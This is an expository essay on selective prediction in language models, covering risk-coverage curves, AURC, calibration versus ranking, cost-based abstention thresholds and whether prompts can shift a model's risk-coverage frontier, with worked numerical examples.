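# Risk-coverage curves as a test of whether language models must trade answering against refusing

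## Risk, coverage and the option not to answer

Selective prediction means letting a predictive system answer only when an error is unlikely. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s, often under the name "reject option". Medical diagnosis is a typical use, since a wrong output there can do more harm than no output. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also withhold an answer by replying "I don't know". How readily they do so depends partly on the prompt, meaning the instructions and other text given to the model with the question.

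A model that answers less will usually err less. Suppose a model answers all of a hundred questions and gets forty wrong. Its developer then adds an instruction to answer only when sure, and the model answers fifty and gets ten wrong, so its error rate drops from 40% to 20%. To tell whether it has become better at choosing what to answer or only more cautious, we also need the error rate, under the old prompt, of the fifty answers in which it had most confidence. If that rate was also 20%, the developer could have had the same result by discarding the less confident half of the old answers, and the model has only moved along the same risk-coverage curve.

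A model can attempt about the right share of problems and still choose some of the wrong ones. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained small open-weight models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. One version of Qwen3-4B, trained on explanations written by a stronger model, chose to attempt 82.4% of a set of mathematics problems. This was close to the 81.8% it could solve, counting a problem as solvable if at least one of five attempts succeeded. Yet only 79.0% of its decisions were correct, fewer than if it had attempted everything. A version trained by reinforcement learning decided correctly 87.8% of the time. Signal detection theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a system tells the cases apart, from criterion, which is how ready it is to respond.

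### What counts as abstention

A model can decline to answer for largely unrelated reasons. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, wrote pairs of queries to isolate them. In one pair, the queries are who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. Another pair requests the release date of the film *Casino Royale*, once with the year that identifies which film is meant and once without it. The last pair requests a tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan and one on picking the lock of a front door.

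*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), uses "abstention" for refusals based on the query, the model's knowledge or human values. Here, abstention means only withholding an answer because it may be wrong. Declining a request because fulfilling it may do harm is a safety refusal. A model that refuses to write a lock-picking tutorial may be able to write an accurate one, in which case no estimate of its chance of being right would flag the request. Wen and colleagues likewise note that alignment with human values is hard to express in terms of model confidence.

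Questions that have no answer need separate treatment too. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, draw the line by asking who would fail. If no person or system could answer from the material given, the question is unanswerable; abstention concerns the questions that this particular model would get wrong if someone forced it to reply. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, sort questions that lack a definite answer into six overlapping kinds:

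- nobody knows the answer;
- the question rests on a false premise;
- the answer may have changed since the model's training;
- the answer depends on personal viewpoint;
- the context leaves out a needed fact;
- the asker's intention is unclear.

If someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight, the question lacks a fact needed to calculate the dose.

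When a question is unanswerable, "there is no answer" is the correct output, and a model can be sure or unsure of it as of any other. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a system for checking scientific claims that separates this kind of output from abstention. The system can return "not enough information" as a verdict, and it can abstain from any verdict, including that one, when its confidence is low. Mixing answerable and unanswerable questions in one test can make the results misleading, because every definite answer to an unanswerable question counts as an error. A model that has only learned to spot trick questions will therefore show a lower error rate without judging its own knowledge any better.

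Refusals look much the same whatever the reason for them, and they also seem to share part of their internal mechanism. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activations of six models of seven to nine billion parameters on 213 matched sets of prompts. They measured the average shift in activations between a prompt that the model answers and a near-identical one that it declines. The shifts for missing knowledge and for safety pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest (1 would mean the same direction). A classifier trained to recognise the safety cases also sorted 80 to 86% of the knowledge cases correctly, but one trained on the knowledge cases sorted only 58 to 63% of the safety cases correctly, where guessing gives 50%. Itai and colleagues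 found, mainly in Qwen3-4B, that pushing the activations along the direction for one reason for refusing changed how often the model refused for the others.

An instruction aimed at one kind of declining may therefore affect another, which is a good reason to count them separately. These two studies are limited as evidence about abstention in the narrow sense, though, because their knowledge cases are unanswerable questions about invented or otherwise unsupported things, rather than answerable questions that the model got wrong.

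### From the reject option to the risk-coverage curve

The measures come from pattern recognition. Chow first wrote on the subject in 1957, and his *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave an optimum rule for rejecting uncertain cases and a general relation between the error rate and the reject rate. His solution assumes that the underlying probabilities are fully known. El-Yaniv and Wiener named the risk-coverage trade-off in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010) and studied what a system can achieve when it has to learn from a limited sample. They showed that, even for simple linear classifiers, a learner that must never err has to reject every case on some distributions of data.

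The definitions have barely changed since. Take n questions and the answer that the model would give to each. Let eᵢ be 1 if answer i is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let κᵢ be its confidence score, which is any number used to rank answers from most to least likely to be correct. Choose a threshold θ, and let gᵢ be 1 if κᵢ ≥ θ, so that the model gives the answer, and 0 if it abstains. Then

coverage = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

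risk = (e₁g₁ + e₂g₂ + … + eₙgₙ) / (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Withheld answers are excluded from risk, whether they were right or wrong, so correct answers that the model withholds are counted only in the loss of coverage. Risk is undefined at zero coverage because its denominator, the number of answers given, is zero.

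Each threshold θ gives one pair of coverage and risk. The risk-coverage curve plots these pairs as θ falls from a value that only the most confident answer passes to one that every answer passes. A model that answers or says "I don't know" under a given prompt, without a confidence score, has only one such pair, called its operating point.

Ten answers are enough to illustrate the curve. Ranked from most to least confident, they are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong and wrong.

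| Answers given | Last answer admitted | Coverage | Wrong so far | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | wrong | 40% | 1 | 25.0% |
| 5 | right | 50% | 1 | 20.0% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 1 | 16.7% |
| 7 | wrong | 70% | 2 | 28.6% |
| 8 | right | 80% | 2 | 25.0% |
| 9 | wrong | 90% | 3 | 33.3% |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 4 | 40.0% |

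Risk rises with coverage overall, but not steadily. It falls between 40% and 60% coverage because the two answers the model adds are both right. At 50% coverage the risk is 20%, so a model with this curve matches the result that the developer in the opening example got with the new instruction, without needing that instruction.

To compress a curve into one number, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, take the mean of the risk over all the thresholds. This is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. With rₖ for the risk when the model gives only its k most confident answers,

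AURC = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) for the ten answers is about 0.189, and lower is better. A perfect ranking would put the six right answers first, so risk would stay at zero up to 60% coverage and the area would be about 0.113. Geifman and colleagues subtract this best possible area from the AURC and call the result the excess AURC. It is about 0.076 here and would be zero for a perfect ranking. A random ranking would have an expected risk of 40% at every coverage, so its expected area would be 0.4.

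*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) reports that AURC has become the leading measure for systems of this kind, and shows that it can be read as an error rate in which some errors weigh more than others. Among the ten answers, the error in fourth place contributes 0.110 of the total AURC of 0.189, because it counts toward the risk at seven of the ten coverages, including low ones where the risk is averaged over few answers. The error in last place contributes only 0.010. AURC therefore mostly measures confident mistakes, which may not be what a user cares about.

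### Where the ranking comes from

The same answers can produce very different curves, since the curve depends on the score as well as the model. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017), which brought the method to deep learning, compared two scores on one image classifier. The first was the probability the network assigned to its top label. The second, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random parts of the network over repeated runs and measures how much the output varies. When the classifier answered for 60% of the ImageNet images, its error rate was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second. On two easier image datasets, the two scores gave nearly identical results.

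Kamath and colleagues applied the approach to question answering. They trained a model on one dataset and tested it on an equal mixture of that dataset and an unfamiliar one. They then measured the share of questions it could answer while keeping 80% of its answers right. Ranking answers by the model's own probabilities gave a coverage of 48%. A small separate classifier, trained to predict the model's errors from features such as answer length and the top five probabilities, raised this to 56%. A perfect ranking would have allowed 75%. The model's answers are the same in all three cases, so the error rate at full coverage is identical, and coverage differs only because each ranking withholds different answers.

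For today's language models, the easiest confidence score to compute is token probability. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each. The score can be the product of these probabilities over the whole answer or the lowest of them. A second score is stated confidence, a figure the model gives in words when asked how sure it is. Kirichenko and colleagues cite several studies in which stated confidence worked poorly or failed to generalise, and one in which further training improved it. A third score, known as P(True), is the probability the model gives to "true" when it is shown its proposed answer and asked whether it is true.

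Measuring agreement between samples takes more computing. The model answers the same question several times with some randomness, and the score is the share of samples that give the same answer. Semantic entropy first groups the samples by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It is Paris" count as the same answer. It then computes −Σ p log p, where p is the share of samples in each group. The result is zero when all samples agree and grows as they spread across groups, so low entropy means high confidence. The last method is a probe, a small classifier that uses the network's internal activations to predict whether the model will be right.

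Yang and colleagues compared several of these on mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B. They measured macro F1, which averages performance over the decisions to attempt and to delegate and equals 1 when every decision is right. The lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76. Agreement among five samples scored 0.78 and semantic entropy 0.75, so generating four extra answers made little difference. Training-free methods that used only the question scored at most 0.57. These results cover one small model on one kind of task, and they describe decisions at a single threshold rather than whole curves. Still, in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) likewise report that most of the scores they tried performed equally well in their method, on multiple-choice questions.

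### When an answer is worth giving

A curve shows what is on offer, and where to stop on it depends on what errors cost. Suppose that a correct answer earns α, a wrong one costs β and abstaining earns γ. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns pα − (1 − p)β on average. That is at least as good as abstaining when

pα − (1 − p)β ≥ γ

Gathering the terms in p gives p(α + β) ≥ β + γ, and so the model should answer when

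p ≥ (β + γ) / (α + β)

With α = 1, β = 4 and γ = 0, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, it drops to 50%. If neither wrong answers nor abstentions change the score, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. Ordinary accuracy scoring works this way, which is why Abdaljalil and colleagues complain that it rewards guessing.

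This is Chow's rule in different units. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) states the original form, which is to abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from rejecting. If a right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of ε, the rule is to answer when the chance of error is at most ε. In the example with the 80% threshold, ε is 0.2.

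When some errors are worse than others, a single confidence threshold is not enough. Abdaljalil and colleagues assume that endorsing an unsupported scientific claim is worse than rejecting a sound one. If the penalty were 9 for the first mistake and 4 for the second, with α = 1 and γ = 0 as before, a model should be 90% sure before it endorses a claim and 80% sure before it rejects one.

Often nobody can quantify the harm of an error. One can then fix the highest acceptable risk and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise risk. Franc and colleagues proved that the best policy has the same form in these cases as when the harm is known. The model answers questions whose expected loss is below a cut-off, which differs between the cases, and if necessary chooses at random whether to answer those exactly at the cut-off.

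In practice, people find that position from a sample of questions with known answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv wrote a procedure that does this and guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the error rate stays below a chosen limit. On ImageNet, it kept the error rate to 2% with 99.9% probability while answering for almost 60% of the pictures. An answer counted as right if the true label was among the network's top five. Such guarantees hold only if new questions resemble the sample. When Salem and colleagues changed the mix of question groups somewhat, a standard threshold of this kind exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials.

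### Calibration and ranking

The payoff rule requires p to be a true probability, while the risk-coverage curve requires only a score that ranks answers, and this difference often causes confusion. A score is calibrated when its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. It ranks well when right answers score above wrong ones. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv treat calibration and ranking as separate tasks, and a score can easily succeed at one and fail at the other.

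Suppose the ten answers above carry confidences of 99%, 98%, 97% and so on down to 90%. The model is badly overconfident, since its average confidence is 94.5% and only 60% of the answers are right, but the curve is still the one in the table. Replacing the scores with 50%, 45%, 40% and so on doesn't change the curve either. A threshold admits every answer that scores above it, so any transformation that keeps the order admits the same answers if the threshold is transformed to match. Now suppose instead that all ten answers carry a confidence of 60%. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for choosing among the answers. It can answer everything or nothing, and anyone who picks a subset at random should expect 40% of it to be wrong.

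Calibration matters again when someone uses the scores to decide whether to answer. Under the payoffs α = 1, β = 4 and γ = 0, the best possible score with this ranking is 3, from giving only the first three answers. The overconfident model's ten scores are all above 80%, so a rule to answer at 80% makes it answer every question, earning six points and losing sixteen. The loss comes from where the threshold falls relative to its scores, since the same ranking could have earned 3.

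Calibration and ranking are not fully separate when a model is more overconfident on some groups of questions than on others. Kamath and colleagues found that their model was more overconfident on questions from unfamiliar datasets than on familiar ones. The scores might rank answers well within each group, but when the groups are mixed, the inflated scores rank wrong answers about unfamiliar material above right answers about familiar material. Correcting the two groups by different amounts changes the order, and therefore the curve. A single order-preserving correction of all the scores can't change either.

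## What it means for a prompt to shift the curve

People discussing models that can abstain use "the trade-off" to mean at least five different things. A prompt can change some of them but not others, so anyone who says the trade-off is fixed, or that a prompt improved it, needs to specify which one they mean.

### Five things called the trade-off

A model's operating point under a given prompt is the easiest thing to observe, but it reveals little. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cautious model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those answers right, and a bolder one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The cautious model answers only 0.05% of all questions wrongly, against 8% for the bolder one, but it also answers only 4.95% correctly, against 72%. Neither comparison shows which model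 is better at choosing which answers to withhold, because the bolder model might also be right 99% of the time if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

To find out whether a prompt shifts the curve, we need the model's frontier, meaning its risk-coverage curve under that prompt for a specific confidence score. Different scores give different frontiers. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports results for Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. At 80% coverage, ranking answers by the average likelihood of their tokens gave an error rate of 36.9%, while ranking them by the model's own check of each answer gave 27.1%.

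Neither score necessarily captures everything the model represents about its answers. The best curve obtainable from the model would come from ranking answers by their chance of being right given all of its internal activations. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use a similar ideal, ranking predictions by their true chance of being right. Nobody can observe that chance directly. A probe on the activations gives one achievable curve, but a better probe might give a lower one.

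The envelope is the lowest risk that any prompt in a stated set reaches at each coverage, whereas an operating point, a frontier or a best obtainable curve describes a single prompt. If prompt A has a risk of 10% at 40% coverage and 30% at 80% coverage, and prompt B has 15% and 25% at the same coverages, the envelope is 10% at 40% coverage and 25% at 80% coverage. Adding a prompt to the set can lower the envelope but never raise it.

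Lastly, accuracy alone sets limits on what any ranking can do. Suppose that a model forced to answer n questions would get a share a of them right, and that it actually answers a share c. There are a × n right answers to give. If c is no greater than a, a perfect ranking gives only right answers and the risk is zero. If c is greater than a, the right answers run out and the remaining (c − a) × n answers must be wrong. Dividing by the c × n answers given,

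lowest possible risk = max(0, (c − a) / c) = max(0, 1 − a/c)

Withholding answers at random removes right and wrong ones in proportion, so the expected risk stays at 1 − a at every level of coverage. *CorrectGuard* (2026), which ranks the decisions of security filters by how likely they are to be correct, plots this flat line as its baseline. With a = 0.6 and c = 0.8, the lowest possible risk is 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 25%, while random withholding gives an expected risk of 40%. A ranking that withheld only right answers would raise the risk to 50%, which is worse than chance.

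At 80% coverage, the ten ranked answers in the earlier table have a risk of 25%, the lowest possible at that coverage, because the two withheld answers are both wrong. At 50% coverage, their risk is 20%, although zero was possible.

Even the best obtainable curve usually lies above the accuracy limit. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 90% chance of being right and half have a 30% chance, and nothing in the model distinguishes the answers within each half. Its accuracy is again 60%. To cover 80 questions out of 100, it should give all 50 answers from the better half and any 30 from the other. It can then expect 5 + 21 = 26 errors, a risk of 32.5%. No score could lower that to the 25% limit, because the model has no information that separates right answers from wrong ones within each half.

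The accuracy limit can also show that the answers themselves have changed. If a model with 60% accuracy under an old prompt has a risk of 20% at 80% coverage under a new one, it now answers at least 64% of the questions correctly, which it could not have done just by choosing better which of the old answers to withhold.

### Three effects of a prompt

A prompt can move the model along a frontier, shift the frontier, or leave the model's own decisions about when to answer worse than its confidence score would allow. Suppose, as in the opening example, that the highest-scoring half of the answers had a risk of 20% under the old prompt. The table gives invented results for four new prompts, all at 50% coverage.

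| Effect of the new prompt | Risk in the half with the highest scores | Risk in the half that the model chose to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the model along the old frontier | 20% | 20% |
| Shifts the frontier down | 10% | 10% |
| Leaves decisions worse than the score allows | 20% | 30% |
| Shifts the frontier down and worsens decisions | 10% | 20% |

The last row has the same operating point as the top one, so an operating point on the old frontier doesn't prove that the prompt only moved the model along that frontier. The frontier may have improved without the model using the improvement. To fill in the middle column, an experimenter needs an answer and a score for every question, including those on which the model abstained. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gets these by requiring a best guess after each abstention.

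Zong and colleagues varied the rewards and penalties stated in the prompt, with and without a list of norms about truthful communication. GPT-5 mini's operating points lay near one common curve, as they would if the prompts moved the model along a single frontier. Under one of these prompts, the model answered 56.4% of the questions and got 35.5% of those answers wrong. Selecting the same share of questions by stated confidence left 32.3% wrong. Llama-3-8B did better with its own decisions, which left 51.5% of its answers wrong, than with the ranking, which left 57.1% wrong. When a model's decisions beat ranking by its score, they reflect information that the score lacks, so the frontier drawn from that score is not the best obtainable curve.

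These comparisons are fragile because a model's answers can change along with the prompt. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, studied 12 training checkpoints of open models with three to eight billion parameters. The abstentions came from a prompt that stated a confidence threshold, but the P(True) scores were for answers given under a prompt that forbade abstaining. At matched coverage, the models withheld on average about 7 more right answers per 100 abstentions than a threshold on P(True) would have, though individual checkpoints ranged from 29 fewer to 19 more. Correcting for answers that changed between the prompts gave an average of about 1 with one method and 15 with another, so the average stayed positive but its size is very uncertain.

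A model can also choose well which questions to answer at its own coverage and still answer too many or too few for the stakes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tests for this by checking whether a model with fixed weights changes how often it abstains when the stated penalty for errors changes.

### Three claims that the trade-off is intrinsic

In the weakest sense, an "intrinsic" trade-off is one that exists whenever a model's answers and its ranking of them are both imperfect. This follows from arithmetic, because if even one wrong answer ranks above a right one, any threshold that excludes every wrong answer must exclude that right one too. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* describes a "fundamental trade-off" close to this, in which more selective systems can achieve lower risk but answer fewer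 queries.

A stronger claim is that a model's weights, the numerical parameters it learns in training, alone determine the frontier. If so, a prompt could make the model more or less cautious but would not change the risk at any given coverage.

A model's weights do not always fix which point on the curve it occupies, because a prompt can move it. When Moon added one line to a prompt, limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain", the average abstention rate rose from 20% to 91%. Zhang and colleagues come close to saying that the weights do fix the point when they describe models trained to abstain as each having an "intrinsic answer rate". They trained models by one such method with three different rewards for abstaining, and coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings.

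Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others. Moon's result shows that a prompt can move the operating point a long way, which is compatible with a fixed frontier. A shift in the frontier would not change the arithmetic.

### The argument from a shifted curve

A comparison of prompts can test whether the weights fix the frontier. The argument that they do not runs as follows:

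1. The same model receives the same questions under two prompts, and the same answer earns the same mark under both.
2. Each curve reflects what the model can do under that prompt, rather than a poor confidence score.
3. At some matched coverage, the two risks differ by more than chance would explain.
4. If the weights alone fixed the frontier, the risks would not differ.
5. Therefore the frontier's position depends on the prompt.

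Using one grader throughout does not guarantee premise 1, because prompts also change how a model phrases its replies. In Moon's experiment, 12.7% of the replies to the prompt with a stated threshold declared an abstention in their opening sentence. The main grader, itself a language model, classified another 7.7% as abstentions even though their opening sentences did not declare one. When a fixed text-matching rule replaced this grader, Moon could compare the models' decisions with P(True) on only four checkpoints. On those four, the estimated excess of withheld right answers rose from about 10 to 30 per 100 abstentions. If one prompt produces more hedging than another, part of an apparent shift could come from the grader. A useful check would be to have people label the replies without knowing which prompt produced each one.

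Premise 2 is harder to establish. If a prompt demanded a confident tone and the model then stated 95% confidence in every answer, the frontier for stated confidence would collapse to a single point at full coverage. Yet the activations might still distinguish right answers from wrong ones as well as before. Zhang and colleagues found something similar with training instead of prompting. Training for accuracy often weakened the confidence scores taken from a model's own outputs, but a probe refitted to the trained model worked nearly as well as before.

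It therefore helps to draw the curves with several scores and to refit any probe for each prompt. If a shift appears with only one score, the prompt has changed that score's frontier, which may matter to someone who uses the score, but the best obtainable curve may not have moved.

Premise 3 is a statistical claim that small samples can't test. With ten questions, 50% coverage means five answers, so whether one of them is right or wrong changes the risk by 20 percentage points.

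A language model computes its output from its weights and its whole input, so a new prompt can change both its answers and its scores. The claim that the weights fix the frontier therefore has content only if it means that these changes do not move the curve. Premise 4 follows from the claim read this way, whether the lower risk came from better answers or from a better choice of which answers to withhold. Distinguishing these two causes requires a further calculation.

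The conclusion refutes only the claim about where the frontier lies. Suppose a new prompt raises accuracy from 60% to 70% and lowers risk at every coverage. The model still gets 30% of its answers wrong if it answers everything, and it has to withhold some answers to lower that error rate. By the accuracy limit, a model can reach zero risk at 80% coverage only if its accuracy is at least 80%, whatever the prompt. Each prompt has its own curve, and whoever deploys the model still has to choose a point on it.

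### Whether the envelope belongs to the weights

A defender of the fixed frontier can grant that two prompts have different curves and say that both use the model imperfectly. For a given model, set of questions and grading method, every possible prompt yields some curve, so the weights determine the lowest risk that any prompt could reach at each coverage. On this view, a better prompt brings the model closer to this limit without changing it.

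I think this is right, but it supports a different claim. The envelope over all prompts would exist even if individual prompts had very different curves, so its existence gives no reason to expect two particular prompts to share a curve. A developer choosing between two prompts has to know the curve for each.

The envelope over all prompts also reveals little about the model's weights, because one of those prompts contains the answer key. Theoretical results make the point more generally for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that a single transformer of finite size can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) shows that a transformer with one attention layer and random, untrained weights can approximate any function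 in a broad class of continuous functions. Its knowledge of the function comes from a soft prompt, a series of vectors in place of words, which contains the function's values at a number of sample points. For a new input, the network returns an average of those values, weighted towards the nearest points.

Both results concern what some prompt could do in an idealised network, and they don't show that an ordinary sentence could do the same to a chatbot. They are still a reason to state which set of prompts an envelope covers. One sensible rule is that a single prompt must serve every question. This would exclude the prompts found by Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023, *What's the Magic Word?*), who searched for a separate prompt for each of many Wikipedia passages. With at most ten tokens, they could make the actual next token the model's top choice at least 97% of the time. The rule would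 not exclude Hsu and Lai's construction, whose prompt works for every input, so we also need a rule against prompts that supply the answers. Under both rules, the envelope describes something about the model, but it depends on the rules as well as the weights.

Finding no shift proves little about untried prompts because there are so many of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. One well-supported shift refutes the claim that all prompts share a frontier, but twenty prompts on a common curve support it only for those twenty and others like them. Bhargava and colleagues treat their search results as only a lower bound on what prompts can achieve, since a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt would work. They also found that four tokens or fewer could make some of the model's least likely next tokens the most likely, so ordinary prompts may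 be a poor guide to unusual ones.

An upper bound would require a proof, and the proof by Bhargava and colleagues covers only a single self-attention head, one component of a transformer. In practice, a null result is most informative when the prompts fairly represent what developers write and the test could have detected a small difference. Even then, the result applies only to prompts of that kind.

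### Hard cases

A prompt that supplies facts shifts the frontier under these definitions. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and the prompt contains the answers to 20 of the other 40. If the model uses them, its accuracy rises to 80%, and the lowest possible risk at 80% coverage falls from 25% to zero. This shift comes from the added facts, so it gives no reason to think that the wording of an instruction matters. To test whether wording matters, an experimenter should include the same facts with both instructions.

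Extra reasoning steps add computation rather than facts. In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) made two reasoning models think for between 500 and 8,000 tokens about each of 30 competition mathematics problems, inserting "Wait" when a model tried to stop early. Longer reasoning improved accuracy when the models had to answer everything. When they gave only answers above a high confidence threshold, longer reasoning sometimes made those answers less accurate.

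Longer reasoning also raised coverage by bringing more answers above the threshold, so the higher risk alone doesn't mean the trade-off got worse. Suppose five answers pass after short reasoning, all of them correct, and fifteen pass after long reasoning, three of them wrong. Risk rises from zero to 20%. But if the five most confident of the fifteen are all correct, the frontier at the original coverage is no worse. Reasoning can shift a frontier, so a test of wording alone should hold the amount of reasoning constant.

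A prompt that makes a model with 60% accuracy abstain on a random fifth of the questions leaves its risk at 40%, but lowers the share of all questions that it answers wrongly from 40% to 32%. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls this share the generalised risk. Zhang and colleagues, who call it the hallucination rate, warn that withholding answers at random lowers it without improving any decision.

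If a model abstains at random, the share of its withheld answers that are wrong will only match the base error rate, here 40%, as *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) points out. Zong and colleagues subtract the share of right answers that a model withholds from the share of wrong answers that it withholds. Random abstention gives 20% − 20% = 0, while perfect choices at this coverage would give 50% − 0 = 50%. If the forced answers and their scores haven't changed, the frontier hasn't changed either. The prompt has only made the model worse at choosing which answers to withhold than it could be if it used those scores.

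Curves can also cross, and then neither prompt has the better frontier overall. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* (Provost and Fawcett, 2000) gives an example that also applies to answers. Of 100 answers, 50 are right. Under prompt A, the score puts 20 right answers at the top, while under prompt B it puts 20 wrong answers at the bottom. In both cases, the rest are ordered at random.

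| Coverage | Expected risk under prompt A | Expected risk under prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 80% | 46.9% | 37.5% |

Prompt A is better below 50% coverage and prompt B is better above it. An average over the whole curve does not show this, and the comparison also depends on which average is used. The area under the risk-coverage curve is about 0.30 for A and 0.39 for B, but the average generalised risk, which Traub and colleagues recommend instead, is 0.20 for both. On a set of small photographs, they found that the area under the curve gave a better score to a system with lower accuracy and a worse ranking, because the other system had made a few very confident errors.

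The two prompts can do better together than either does alone. Suppose a coin toss sends each question either to prompt A, which makes no errors at 20% coverage, or to prompt B, which makes 30 errors per 100 questions at 80% coverage. On average, the combination answers 50 of every 100 questions and gets 15 wrong, a risk of 30%. Provost and Fawcett proved that random mixing can reach any point on the straight line between two classifiers when the axes are the shares of positive and negative cases accepted. Anyone who reports an envelope should therefore specify whether it allows mixing.

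Adding unanswerable questions breaks premise 1 if only one of the prompts is tested on them, and it can mislead even if both are. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answerable questions right, and the test adds 25 unanswerable ones. If the model gives a definite answer to everything, its risk is 65/125 = 52%. A prompt that makes it abstain on exactly the 25 unanswerable questions lowers coverage to 80% and risk to 40%, the lowest risk possible at that coverage with 60 right answers. The model still answers every answerable question, and its risk on those is still 40%. A different prompt could reach the same coverage and risk by making the model withhold 25 wrong answers to answerable questions while still answering all the unanswerable ones.

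Spotting questions with no right answer is a skill that systems often lack. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) deletes the right option from multiple-choice questions, so every remaining option is wrong. Two of the thresholding methods it compares abstained on only 27% and 17% of these questions. Separate curves for answerable and unanswerable questions would show which skill a prompt has improved.

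## Separating better answers from better choices of what to withhold

Lower risk at matched coverage can come from better answers or from better choices of what to withhold, and Zhang and colleagues worked out how to calculate each contribution. They wanted to compare models trained to abstain with ordinary models whose least confident answers are discarded afterwards, but the calculation also works for prompts.

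### Deriving the formula

Suppose a model first answers all N questions and gets W of them wrong. Under a new method, it answers a share c of the questions and abstains on the rest. It now gives right answers to F questions that it got wrong before, and wrong answers to B questions that it got right before. Of the questions on which it now abstains, it had got H wrong. So W − F − H of the original errors remain, and B new errors join them:

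errors = W − (F − B) − H

The model gives cN answers, and dividing by this number gives the risk:

r(c) = W/(cN) − (F − B)/(cN) − H/(cN)

Let r₀ = W/N be the error rate before anyone applied the method. Let G_ans = (F − B)/(cN), the net number of corrected answers per answer given. The model withholds (1 − c)N answers, so let G_dis = H/((1 − c)N), the share of them that had been wrong. Then

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

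G_ans measures the gain in answering ability, and G_dis measures the ability to distinguish which answers to withhold. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. The new method corrects 4 answers, makes 1 correct answer wrong, and withholds 30, of which 24 had been wrong.

| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 53 | 1 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong at first | 4 | 12 | 24 | 40 |
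| Total | 57 | 13 | 30 | 100 |

The model makes 13 errors in 70 answers, a risk of 18.6%. The formula gives the same result, since 0.4/0.7 − 3/70 − (0.3/0.7) × 0.8 = 40/70 − 3/70 − 24/70 = 13/70.

A threshold on a confidence score doesn't change any answers, so its G_ans is zero. If it withheld the same 30 answers, 16 of the remaining 70 answers would be wrong, or 22.9%. For only 13 errors to remain, 27 of the 30 withheld answers would have to be wrong.

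Random withholding gives a G_dis equal to r₀, so the baseline for the 80% in this example is 40%, not zero. A one-percentage-point increase in G_dis also lowers risk more at lower coverage, by 0.11 points at 90% coverage, 0.43 points at 70% and 4 points at 20%.

### Ways of training a model to abstain

Zhang and colleagues compared thresholds with three ways of training a model to abstain (R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO) and applied the formula to TruthRL. R-Tuning trains a model to reproduce example replies. In their version, each example gives the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the starting model had answered correctly or "I am unsure" if it hadn't. They counted replies marked as unsure as abstentions.

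*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model, scoring each reply +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The model generates a group of replies to each question, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. An abstention scores above average when the group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, and below average when most of the group is right.

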